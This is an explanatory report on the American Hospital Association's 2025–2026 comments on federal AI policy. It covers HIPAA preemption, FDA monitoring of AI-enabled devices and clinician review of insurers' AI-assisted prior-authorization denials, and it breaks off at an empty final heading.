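# The American Hospital Association's comments on the 2025 White House AI Action Plan

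## What did the White House ask in early 2025, and what is on record from the hospitals?

The American Hospital Association (AHA) is the main lobby for hospitals in the United States. In 2025 the White House twice asked the public for advice on artificial intelligence. In February it asked what a national AI Action Plan should contain, and in September, two months after publishing the plan, it asked which regulations hold AI back. The AHA answered the September request in a long letter dated 27 October 2025. It is uncertain whether the AHA also answered the February request, because no public text of such an answer has surfaced. The date matters for any comments attributed to the AHA "on the Action Plan", because the October letter came too late to influence the plan published in July.

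### The executive order and the March request

The plan began with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. Three days earlier, he had revoked President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which the new administration said had imposed burdensome requirements on private developers. In the January order, Trump set a goal of American dominance in AI and called for an Action Plan to achieve it. The national security advisor, the president's science and technology assistant, and an adviser known as the "AI and Crypto Czar" were to lead the work.

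On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a request for information (RFI), a formal federal invitation for public comment. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, as *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Comments were due by 15 March, hence the name "the March request". A press release, the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), carried the same invitation to a wider audience.

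OSTP mainly asked which policy actions deserve the highest priority. It suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy use and export controls. Health care was not on the list, but respondents could raise any AI policy topic, and several of the suggested ones bear directly on hospitals, including data privacy, cybersecurity, the explainability of AI outputs, and education and workforce. OSTP also asked for concrete proposals and limited each person or institution to one reply of no more than 15 pages.

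The White House (2025) announced in April that it had published more than 10,000 comments, which it said had come in over seven weeks, though the official notice allowed a little over five. The public archive belongs to NITRD, the federal program for networking and information technology research, whose coordination office collected the comments for OSTP. It holds 10,068 comments, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the request.

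An RFI binds neither side, and OSTP promised only to consider the comments. It had not proposed a draft rule, so a hospital group could not object to particular wording or expect a reply to its objections. Respondents gained a chance to put ideas in front of the people drafting the plan, and a place in the public record. They all had to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution". That makes influence hard to trace, since officials could adopt a sentence from a hospital letter without crediting it, and a resemblance between a comment and the plan might be coincidence.

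The AI Action Plan was not binding. The White House released three executive orders alongside it that do have authority over federal agencies, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The AHA and the agencies it deals with

In its October letter to OSTP, *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025), the AHA says it has nearly 5,000 member hospitals, health systems and other health care organizations. It also lists more than 270,000 affiliated physicians and 2 million nurses and other caregivers as "clinician partners," and counts 43,000 health care leaders in its professional groups. The AHA speaks first for its members, the institutions that employ clinicians, buy software and send bills, and a nurse or physician may want something different from AI than the hospital does.

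Most of the federal rules that concern hospitals come from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes two agencies involved in medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, and sets rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits. HHS also enforces the privacy and security rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law that protects health information.

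A payer is an insurer or public program that pays for care. Prior authorization is a payer's requirement that it approve a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. Hospitals and payers have long fought over these approvals, and that dispute led the AHA to seek limits on how insurers use AI.

### Did the AHA answer the March request?

A search found no public text of an AHA comment from March 2025, but the AHA may still have sent one. The most reliable way to check whether the government archive's 10,068 responses include one from the AHA is to look at the archive's list of respondents. Another way is to use a database built by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. According to *AI Action Plan* (2025), a news item from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the database summarizes recommendations from the responses and lets users sort them by organization.

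The AHA's October letter to OSTP offers some indirect evidence that the association had not written to that office about AI seven months earlier. In the letter, Ashley Thompson, the AHA's senior vice president for public policy, listed earlier advice on cutting regulation that the AHA had given to HHS, the Office of Management and Budget, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. Thompson did not mention any earlier comment to OSTP, though this would have been the natural place to do so.

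Thompson welcomed "the additional opportunity to provide comments to OSTP". That sentence comes straight after the list of the four other bodies, so "additional" more likely means in addition to them than that there had been an earlier opportunity to comment to OSTP.

A news item of 23 February 2026 is slightly stronger evidence because in it the American Hospital Association listed its earlier replies to federal requests on AI. It named one to OSTP on reducing the regulatory burden for AI, which matches the October letter, and others to the FDA and CMS, but none from March 2025. The AHA introduced the list with the word "including", so it may not be complete. Together, these omissions make a March filing less likely but don't rule it out.

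The AHA's October positions are no substitute for the missing text. Thompson was answering a narrower question, about regulations that hinder AI, under a different docket (OSTP-TECH-2025-0067) and after the finished plan was public. The letter closes with an offer to work with OSTP on "other areas of OSTP's AI Action Plan", so a reader could mistake it for a comment on the plan's drafting.

### What other health organizations filed

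Another lobby with a similar name, the Federation of American Hospitals, adds to the confusion. It is separate from the AHA and represents more than 1,000 for-profit hospitals and health systems. The Federation of American Hospitals (2025) did answer the March request, in a letter sent on 14 March under the name of its president, Charles N. Kahn III. Both groups then wrote to OSTP on 27 October 2025. In its October letter, the federation reused passages from March and still thanked OSTP for the chance to take part in the plan's "development process", three months after the plan had come out.

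In March, the Federation's central request was a single federal framework for AI in health care, including a national privacy law, that would expressly override state laws. Its members work in 46 states, and it warned that a patchwork of state AI laws would "severely limit the ability to deploy AI at scale". A hospital chain that has to adapt one AI tool to many sets of rules may decide not to use it. The Federation wanted Washington to build on existing statutes and to legislate only where they fall short. The drawback is that states would lose the power to set stricter protections, and patients would depend on Congress to supply adequate ones.

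The Federation's March request was also broader than the AHA's later one. The Federation wanted federal law to override state rules on AI itself, while the AHA asked Congress in October to strengthen HIPAA's power to override state health privacy laws.

The Federation asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write one set of AI definitions for others to use and to develop ways of measuring whether a system is safe and fit for its purpose. It suggested that NIST could lead work on standards for testing models before use and monitoring them for as long as they are in use.

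Much of the rest of the letter concerns who should be responsible for oversight. The Federation argued that hospitals already manage risk under HIPAA and Medicare's conditions of participation, and that AI rules that interfere with those routines could make care less safe. It therefore asked that any new mandates on transparency, disclosure and patients' right to opt out include a "safe harbor", or exemption, for what HIPAA calls covered entities. These include health insurers as well as hospitals, so an exemption drafted in those terms would have spared insurers the same duties, an odd result for a hospital lobby that worried about insurers' denials elsewhere in the letter.

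The Federation objected to letting each patient opt out of AI because hospitals would have to run two workflows, one with the tools and one without, and train clinicians in both. It proposed instead to tell patients clearly that AI plays a part in their care and to include their agreement in a general consent. That would do little for a patient who objects to one particular tool, because a general consent offers no way to refuse it while accepting the rest.

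The Federation was stricter with the companies that sell AI. It wrote that providers are responsible for the care they give, but that developers of commercial tools must be responsible for harm caused by flaws in those tools. It said developers should test for bias, share the results with customers, explain the limits of their models and market them truthfully. One argument for this division is that a hospital often cannot inspect the data or design behind a product it has bought. The Federation also represents buyers of these tools, who benefit when developers are held responsible.

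The Federation preferred monitoring AI tools once they are in use over requiring government approval of every algorithm beforehand. It opposed strict limits on models that keep learning, licenses for publicly available AI tools, and any rule that every model be fully interpretable, since some advanced systems cannot be. Its main safeguard was a "human in the loop", a person with final authority over clinical decisions who can see the data or sources behind a tool's suggestion and judge whether to rely on it.

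The Federation wrote little about insurers in its letter. It listed "inappropriate denials of service by payers" among several risks of automation, and in a footnote it supported CMS guidance that Medicare Advantage plans may not use AI to deny care without considering the individual patient's circumstances. *FAH Urges Flexible AI Action Plan to Promote Innovation*, its blog post summarizing the letter, lists ten requests, none of which concerns payers. The AHA wrote far more about the subject in October, when it made clinician review of denials one of its main recommendations.

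The Healthcare Leadership Council, an association of chief executives and other senior executives from all sectors of health care, replied jointly with the Confidentiality Coalition, a health privacy alliance. In a 17 March release, *Enable the growth of private-sector AI innovation and advancements to improve health* (2025), the Council reported that it had given OSTP extensive examples of its members' AI tools and supported removing unnecessarily burdensome requirements. AI leaders at UC San Diego Health and UCSF Health, two large Californian health systems, also sent a letter, with co-signatories from other institutions. OSTP therefore had hospital views when it drafted the plan, whether or not the AHA responded.

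### The AHA's AI comments by date

The AHA's comments on AI in 2025 and 2026 include the following:

- 2025, before the October letter: comments to CMS on payment for AI tools, in response to the proposed 2026 payment rules for hospital outpatient care and for physicians.
- 9 October 2025: a statement for a Senate hearing on AI, *AHA Statement of Record for Senate HELP Committee Hearing on AI* (2025). HELP is the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions.
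- 27 October 2025: the October letter to OSTP.
- By February 2026: a reply to the FDA on measuring and evaluating AI-enabled medical devices, in which the American Hospital Association warned of "model bias, hallucinations and model drift".
- 23 February 2026: a reply to HHS on the adoption and use of AI in clinical care.
- 5 October 2026: a blog post responding to a report by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group, about hospitals' use of AI.
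- 19 October 2026: recommendations to the FDA on devices that use generative AI, which AHA News announced in *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: the launch of a webpage, "Artificial Intelligence Policy and Advocacy", for the AHA's letters, statements and fact sheets on the subject.

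## What did the AHA ask for on the regulation of AI in hospitals?

In the October letter, the AHA asked the government to oversee medical AI through existing health care rules instead of creating separate ones. It also asked the government to loosen several privacy and security rules for hospitals and to extend similar rules to companies that sell AI. Five weeks later, it told the FDA how it would divide the work of checking AI tools between those companies and the hospitals that use the tools.

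### Six existing frameworks and their gaps

In its September request, OSTP suggested that older rules may fit AI badly. Regulators designed them around human clinicians and occasional device updates, while a diagnostic tool may update continuously. The American Hospital Association replied that federal rules or standards already apply to AI in six areas, and that separate frameworks "could inadvertently add redundancy and inefficiency". It gave no example of a proposed AI rule that would duplicate an existing one, so its argument depends on how much the existing rules and standards cover.

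HIPAA limits how hospitals, insurers and their contractors use and disclose identifiable health information, and the same limits apply when an AI tool processes the data. It does not address whether the tool's answers are right. It also does not apply to some AI companies, because it binds only covered entities and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them.

For cybersecurity, the AHA pointed to a NIST framework and a set of HHS performance goals, both of which are voluntary for hospitals and software companies.

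Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. The maker generally has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The FDA does not usually regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness information. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also exempts some software that gives clinicians recommendations about a patient ("clinical decision support"), as long as the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendations.

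The FDA widened that exemption in January 2026, when it announced that it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (August 2026), the AHA asked the agency to make this policy permanent.

The transparency requirement, which is about to shrink, applies to electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they offer, such as a readmission risk score, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This information, which ONC calls a "model card", includes who built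 and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, its known limits and how well it performs. The requirement covers only tools that developers supply as part of certified software, according to the law firm Covington's post *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a hospital that buys an imaging algorithm separately may never receive a model card.

ONC finalized a rule eliminating the model card requirement on 26 October 2026, almost exactly a year after the AHA cited it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory stance on AI, according to another law firm's analysis, Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation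 and FHIR-first interoperability*. Most of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect on 27 December and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the model card requirement still applies in early December.

Hospitals have a firmer duty not to discriminate. Rules that HHS finalized in 2024 for Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bar providers and insurers that take federal money from using AI tools that discriminate. A hospital cannot defend itself on the grounds that another company built the tool. HHS wrote in the proposed version that organizations remain responsible even if they do not know how an algorithm works (reproduced in AAPM, 2023). Law360 reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that this left only the clinician liable. The rules do not apply to a developer that takes no federal money,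 and a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone does not violate them.

The last example, the Medicare Advantage rule, bars plans from letting AI "act alone" to deny or end services. It applies to insurers in that program, not to the AI tools hospitals use themselves.

There is no sign that the government has withdrawn any of the other five frameworks, though this doesn't confirm that they are all intact. Even with all six in force, nobody had a general duty to check that administrative tools or exempt decision-support tools stayed accurate. The AHA acknowledged part of this problem in 2024, when Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat and physician, asked for its views. It wrote in its *AHA Response to Representative Bera on Artificial Intelligence* that the FDA's software framework does not address privacy, accountability, transparency, bias or consent, and named the ONC transparency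 rule as the complement that did. By the AHA's account, the end of the model cards therefore leaves a gap in the rules on these issues.

### The rules it wants loosened

The AHA wants to loosen rules that it presented as indirect barriers to AI. None of these rules was written for AI, and the AHA had asked for some of the changes before.

The AHA's broadest request concerns state privacy law. HIPAA generally overrides conflicting state laws, with exceptions mainly for those that protect privacy more strictly. A hospital system in several states may therefore have to follow several sets of rules within one shared electronic record. The AHA argued that this raises costs, obstructs the sharing of information for treatment and holds back AI, because algorithms need good data to be valid. It asked Congress for "full preemption", which would let HIPAA override the stricter state laws too. Patients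 in those states would lose some protection. The AHA said HIPAA is "more than sufficient" to protect privacy, which is hard to reconcile with its warning, later in the same letter, that HIPAA does not cover some AI vendors that hold patient data.

The AHA also asked Congress to change 42 CFR Part 2, the federal confidentiality rules for addiction treatment records. The rules are meant to keep fear of exposure from deterring people from treatment. The AHA objected that providers have to keep these records separate from a patient's other information, which hides important facts from the care team and makes it harder for addiction services to use AI. For instance, an AI tool that flags dangerous prescriptions could miss a history of opioid addiction. The AHA wants these records to follow the same rules as other health information. That would let more people see a patient's most sensitive history,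 and the AHA did not discuss whether this might deter some people from seeking help.

The AHA's third objection was to a 2024 HHS proposal to strengthen the HIPAA security rule, which the AHA said would require hospitals to restore electronic systems and data within 72 hours of a cyberattack. It called this technically infeasible and potentially dangerous, because a hospital rushing to meet the deadline might reconnect its systems before it had finished assessing the threat and isolating the damage. That is a reasonable objection to a fixed deadline, but the AHA went further and asked HHS to make the proposal's requirements voluntary. It also asked to end the duty to report data breaches that affect fewer than 500 people. It is unclear whether HHS has since finalized, revised or dropped the security proposal.

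### What it wants from AI companies

The AHA was stricter on vendors, recommending that any outside company that collects, holds or transmits protected health information meet the same standards as covered entities and business associates. Many AI vendors already do, because they handle data on a hospital's behalf. The change would affect companies outside those two categories, such as the maker of an app that patients send their own records to.

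AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants changes to HIPAA that would make patient information easier for developers to use, whereas the AHA's request would make companies more accountable for holding it. AdvaMed wants the law's definition of "health care operations" to explicitly include the development of AI models, and it wants more flexible standards for removing identities from data.

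In its October letter, the AHA supported voluntary standards for testing AI tools before and after deployment. It stressed that developers need to keep testing their models, because hospitals often cannot examine a "black box" system well enough to find its flaws. A company that skipped the tests would face no penalty unless another rule applied or hospitals refused to buy from it.

The AHA also asked for money and infrastructure. It recommended financial incentives for adopting AI, saying that inadequate reimbursement leaves many hospitals unable to invest in it. The device makers' group AdvaMed (2026) agreed, complaining that CMS had spent eight years asking for comments on digital medicine while doing little. The AHA also cited a federal estimate that over 22% of rural residents lacked adequate broadband in 2020, compared with 1.5% of city residents. It suggested that agencies work together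 on training and possible grants to help patients use digital tools.

### Is "risk-based and sector-specific" a fair summary?

The term "sector-specific" comes from the AHA's 2024 reply to Bera and does not appear in the October letter. In the reply, the AHA argued that government regulates technology best according to how and where people use it. Under that approach, health regulators would oversee AI tools in hospitals, and a general AI law would not govern them. The AHA also described risk as a "sliding scale" that should determine how much human oversight a tool needs. It said that if existing frameworks prove inadequate, Congress might have to amend them or create new ones.

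The term "risk-based" comes from the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (1 December 2025). The FDA had asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect changes over time. The AHA proposed that the amount of monitoring should depend on a device's risk classification, ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance.

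The summary is fair to the AHA's position across these letters, as long as it isn't presented as a quotation from October. But it leaves out that the AHA's position became firmer. In October the AHA wrote to OSTP about voluntary standards, and in December it suggested that the FDA could add monitoring requirements for manufacturers. The two proposals are compatible because the second covers only medical devices, but a reader who knew only the October letter would think the AHA wanted less regulation of AI developers than it does.

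### How the scheme would handle a failing imaging tool

Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. When the FDA cleared it, the software caught 95 of every 100 bleeds. Two years later, the hospital has new scanners and older patients, and the software catches 85. The software is the same, but the scans now differ from the ones used to train it, a problem known as drift.

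The tool is a medical device. It doesn't qualify for the decision support exemption, which excludes software that analyzes medical images. It probably reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the American Hospital Association, more than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the market this way.

After AI software is sold, federal oversight relies heavily on reports of problems. The AHA pointed out that the FDA's reporting system has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for the specific risks of AI. For example, an algorithm could get worse at detecting bleeds without anyone noticing. If a radiologist catches the ones it misses, there may be no injury to report, and the software has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

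Under the AHA's proposal, the manufacturer would do most of the work. It would have to recheck the tool periodically, or continuously if the risk were high enough. Standards would define the performance measures and the level at which a drop triggers further evaluation, and would require the manufacturer to keep users informed. The FDA would add reporting fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is used on. In this example, the manufacturer would detect the fall from 95 to 85, investigate it and warn the hospital, which could then stop using the tool or have radiologists compensate.

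The AHA asked the FDA to keep the burden on hospitals low, saying that they already assess the strengths and limits of their AI models continually. It added that some rural and safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI tools because they lack the staff for these assessments. It wanted training, technical help and possibly grants for those hospitals.

The weak point is that the manufacturer would need the hospital's records. It cannot learn that the tool now misses 15 bleeds in 100 without knowing which patients had a bleed. The AHA did not say who would collect this information or pay for the work. Some of the burden would probably return to the hospital whatever the rules said, because the manufacturer cannot monitor the tool unless the hospital shares its results.

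The AHA wanted easier clearance in exchange for more monitoring. A company adding medical uses to a tool may have to file several 510(k) applications for the same technology, and the AHA said companies often pass the fees on to buyers. It suggested that a company with a detailed monitoring plan could cover more uses in fewer applications. The change would get useful tools to patients sooner, but it would also make safety depend more on monitoring that companies might do badly.

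The scheme would not cover every tool that can drift. The AHA asked the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to administrative AI or exempt decision support. It argued that hospitals often build decision-support tools to address a particular problem for a short time, perhaps six months, and that extra requirements could delay these tools or make them impractical. This is a good argument for exempting temporary tools, but the exemption would also cover permanent ones. The exemption also depends on clinicians being able to judge the basis of a recommendation, yet the AHA argued for holding vendors responsible because hospitals struggle to spot the flaws in opaque models.

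Other groups were predictably divided, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication that reviewed the more than 100 comments the FDA received. The American College of Surgeons agreed that monitoring is the vendor's job. AdvaMed said existing quality rules were enough and that "duplicative" new ones could harm safety and innovation. The AHA had made much the same argument to OSTP about separate AI frameworks. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. But as the brain-scan example shows, a locked model can become less accurate when the patients or the equipment change. Patient advocates wanted more than either side offered, including notice when a company updates a model and measures of harm such as extra visits and delayed care.

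### Generative AI devices

In August 2026 the FDA opened a discussion of devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* suggests scaling requirements to how clinically significant a device's output is and how autonomously the device works, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026). The document is neither draft guidance nor a policy proposal. The FDA also raised the possibility of testing a device's competence before sale, somewhat as medicine tests trainee physicians.

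According to AHA News, the AHA sent its recommendations on 19 October, the last day for comments. Three days later, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because those companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The AHA had taken that position in December 2025 and repeated its call for risk-based vendor standards in August 2026, so it probably still held that position in October.

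Generative AI makes it harder to divide these duties. A device maker may build its product on another company's general-purpose model, and the FDA is considering whether monitoring should extend to that underlying model. If the brain-scan tool worked this way, an update to the model could make the tool less accurate even if the device maker and the hospital had changed nothing. A rule that makes "the vendor" responsible would need to specify whether that means the device maker or the model's developer.

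### Binding duties for others, voluntary ones for hospitals?

The AHA's requests look self-serving when taken together. It wanted mandatory privacy and security duties for AI vendors, monitoring requirements for device makers, and compulsory clinician review when insurers deny care. But it wanted voluntary cybersecurity standards, fewer breach reports and little extra monitoring work for hospitals.

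The AHA replied mainly that the greatest cyber risk lies outside hospitals. It said most breaches of protected health information came from hacks of other targets, including software and service companies. Citing the HHS Office for Civil Rights, it wrote that the number of people affected by health data breaches rose from 27 million in 2020 to 259 million in 2024. It also objected to rules that treat hospitals as at fault when criminals attack them.

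These figures support stronger duties for vendors more than they support voluntary duties for hospitals. One attack, on the payment processor Change Healthcare, accounts for about 190 million of the people affected in 2024, so the total is better evidence of the danger of a single large contractor than of a steady trend. Although most breaches happen elsewhere, a breach at a hospital is no less harmful to its patients.

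The AHA also defended voluntary standards on financial grounds. It cited the consulting firm Kaufman Hall as saying that nearly 40% of hospitals have negative operating margins, and a 2023 article in *Health Affairs Scholar* as saying that administration accounts for more than a quarter of health spending, over $1 trillion a year. A hospital that is losing money may well have to cut services to pay for new security systems. But by the same figure, about 60% of hospitals are not losing money on operations, and the government could help the weaker ones with grants or later deadlines without making the standards voluntary for all.

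The charge that the AHA is self-interested can also be overstated. Hospitals would still be bound by HIPAA and by the anti-discrimination rules, which the AHA did not ask OSTP to weaken. Those rules already hold a hospital responsible for decisions it bases on an algorithm it did not design and may be unable to inspect. As long as they do, the hospital has a fair claim to information and testing from the algorithm's developer.

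## Why does the AHA want limits on insurers' use of AI?

The AHA says that insurers have long denied care that patients need, that hospitals spend money contesting the denials, and that insurers' AI tools make this worse. There is good evidence that insurers wrongly deny some care. The evidence that AI causes many of these wrongful denials is weaker, and the AHA overstated two of the three sources it relied on in October 2025.

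The American Hospital Association's complaint about insurers predates its focus on AI. Its *AHA Statement to Senate Subcommittee on Medicare Advantage Delays and Denials* (2023) urged Congress to oversee Medicare Advantage plans more closely because some were inappropriately restricting care.

### How software enters the decision

Prior authorization starts when a doctor or hospital sends the insurer a request, usually through an online portal. The insurer then checks whether the patient's plan covers the service and whether the patient medically needs it. In Medicare Advantage, employees without clinical training can decide whether the plan covers a service, so a clinician may never review a denial based on coverage.

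*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a model that UnitedHealthcare considered in 2021. It would approve some procedures automatically and set the rest aside for a review team. The model took into account how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much the company would save by approving a request without paying for a review.

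When a hospital asks an insurer to approve sending a stroke patient to a skilled nursing facility, software can approve the request without a clinician at the insurer looking at it. If the software doesn't approve it, a nurse or doctor may read the file, possibly with help from a second tool that picks out the relevant evidence. UnitedHealthcare approved such a tool in April 2021, after tests in which it shortened the average review by six to ten minutes. The reviewer still had to verify the main evidence. If the insurer denies the request, the patient can appeal to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer hired by CMS.

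Software can also influence a case before anyone reviews it. A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth, which has the same owner as UnitedHealthcare, described a coordinator using the nH Predict algorithm to choose the "optimal" placement while the patient was still in the hospital. A doctor who later reviews the request may already know what the algorithm recommended.

A hospital sends the insurer a claim, or bill, after treatment. The insurer can use software to check it against the patient's records and the plan's terms. Denying a claim mainly threatens the hospital's income, whereas denying prior authorization can stop the patient from getting care.

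### What the AHA asked for

In its October letter to OSTP, the American Hospital Association accepted that insurers may use AI to process prior authorizations faster. It asked that a clinician independently review any recommendation to deny care, in part or in full, "whether it is or is not AI-generated". It also asked that the reviewer have the training and expertise to make an informed decision about the patient's condition and the proposed treatment.

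The American Hospital Association had made almost the same request in its 9 October Senate statement, and it called for clinician oversight again in a February 2026 letter to HHS, according to *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The request goes beyond AI, because it also covers denials that a person recommends without software. The AHA did not define "independently", so a doctor who reads the software's recommendation first and agrees with it within a minute might count as an independent reviewer. A stricter rule would require the doctor to judge the file before seeing the recommendation.

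### The 70% figure

The AHA wrote in October that insurers ultimately pay 70% of the claims they initially deny, and that much of the administrative cost is therefore "a complete waste". The letter cites a source in a footnote, but its text doesn't give the year, the number of claims or the type of insurer.

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 claims to each of two insurers. The first denies 50 and later pays 35 of them. The second denies 200 and later pays 140. Both later pay 70% of the claims they denied, but the second insurer makes the hospital contest four times as many denials and leaves 60 claims unpaid instead of 15. Either insurer could have used AI for all of its denials or for none. To measure the effect of AI, a researcher would need to compare denials of similar claims made with and without AI and check how many were wrong.

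The figure shows that a first denial is often not final, and that both sides spend time on claims the insurer ends up paying. Those denials were not necessarily all mistakes, since the hospital may have left out a record or entered the wrong code, then corrected it. If such corrections explain 20 of the first insurer's 35 reversals, better clinical review could have prevented at most 15 of those denials. When a claim stays unpaid, the insurer may have been right or the hospital may have given up.

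The 70% figure also concerns claims, while much of the AHA's argument is about prior authorization, where far fewer people contest a denial. Medicare Advantage plans received more than 46 million prior authorization requests in 2022 and denied about 7.4% of them in full or in part, according to figures that Senate staff took from the health research group KFF. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of those denials.

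The HHS inspector general provides better, independent evidence of wrongful denials. Its staff reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2019 and concluded that the plans should have approved 13% of them. The finding does not show how many of these errors involved AI.

### The Senate investigation

The AHA told OSTP that the Senate staff had found significant increases in denials at certain plans, "in part driven by automated tools". The staff had studied UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which together covered nearly 60% of enrollees. They collected data for 2019 to 2022 and reviewed more than 280,000 pages of company documents. They focused on post-acute care, which patients receive in skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals after leaving an ordinary hospital.

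UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the increase didn't show in the public total.

The company was automating parts of its process during those years, but the timing alone does not prove that automation caused the increase. The most direct evidence is in the minutes about an early 2021 test of the sorting model, which recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model may have corrected some wrongful approvals.

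The other two insurers further complicate the AHA's argument. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, although the number of requests it put through prior authorization grew 57.5% while enrollment grew about 40%. CVS also tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases the company wanted to deny. Insurers may therefore be able to choose how strict a tool is, even if it can only approve requests.

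Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions for its reviewers. The Senate staff could not determine how much Humana used automation to deny requests. Humana's case suggests that human review may not protect patients if the insurer trains reviewers to look for reasons to deny requests.

The staff called their data troubling regardless of whether the decisions came from "predictive technology or human discretion". They did not establish that automation had driven the increases, though the AHA implied that it had. They shared the AHA's concern about weak human review and recommended that CMS expand its rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers. They warned that nurses and doctors might feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" the software's recommendations.

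### The survey of doctors

The AHA also cited a recent American Medical Association (AMA) survey as finding that 62% of doctors think insurers' use of AI is increasing denials of medically necessary care. The closest match is the AMA's 2024 survey on prior authorization. The AMA's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials* reports that 61% of doctors "are concerned" that AI is increasing denials. The survey covered 1,000 practicing physicians, 400 in primary care and 600 specialists, according to Medical Economics (2025).

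The wording matters much more than the one-point difference, because a doctor can worry that AI is increasing denials without believing this has been shown. Doctors also usually cannot tell whether software played a part in a particular decision.

The American Medical Association's next survey, of 1,000 physicians in December 2025, gave a similar result, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Denials, delays and burdens keep growing*. The association's announcement, *AMA survey*, reports that 74% said denials had increased over five years and six in ten were concerned that AI may increase them further. These results are useful measures of doctors' experience and distrust, but they don't measure how much AI has contributed to denials.

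### The Medicare Advantage rule

The CMS rule against letting AI "act alone" in Medicare Advantage denials is close to what the AHA wants. The AHA says the rule also makes plans responsible for ensuring that their tools are accurate and unbiased. Under related rules that took effect in January 2024, plans may use their own coverage criteria only where traditional Medicare's criteria are not "fully established".

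The AHA complained in October about commercial insurers generally, but the CMS rule does not cover the plans that employers offer their workers. A ban on AI acting alone also does not stop a plan from letting software recommend a denial that a person then approves. The AHA's request would go further by covering all insurers and requiring an independent review by someone with relevant expertise.

It is hard to know how well the rule works, because the Senate data end in 2022, before it took effect. In 2024 the Senate staff also complained that CMS did not collect prior authorization data by type of service, which would make an increase like UnitedHealthcare's hard to spot. There is no sign that CMS has since withdrawn the rule, but it is unclear whether the agency has changed it or how strictly the agency was enforcing it in late 2026.

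### The insurers' case

All three insurers told the Senate staff that their automated tools could only approve requests and that physicians made any final denial on medical grounds. If that is accurate, the tools mostly save time for everyone. Insurers such as Blue Shield of California say AI can give doctors almost instant decisions, according to the North Carolina Medical Society.

Faster decisions would help patients. AJMC (2025), a managed care journal, reported that a federal rule due to take effect in January 2026 would require plans to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. Only 12% of clinicians said they consistently received answers that quickly. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes enthusiasm among health systems and insurers for using AI to cut administrative waste.

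Insurers can also argue that a denial does not always harm the patient. The Senate staff acknowledged studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare but did as well or better, such as by returning to the hospital less often. Most of those studies used data from 2018 or earlier, before the increase in denials at UnitedHealthcare.

In June 2025, about 60 insurers pledged to simplify prior authorization and to have a licensed, qualified clinician review every denial made on medical grounds. The pledge is close to the AHA's request, but it is voluntary and leaves out denials based on a plan's terms. The AHA did not mention it in its October letter.

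Doctors doubt that the pledge will change much. In the American Medical Association's December 2025 survey, 33% expected it to make a meaningful difference, and only 24% said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently carried out the reviews. But the survey came before the first major deadline, so it doesn't measure whether insurers have since kept their promise.

### Blue Cross and the hospitals' own AI

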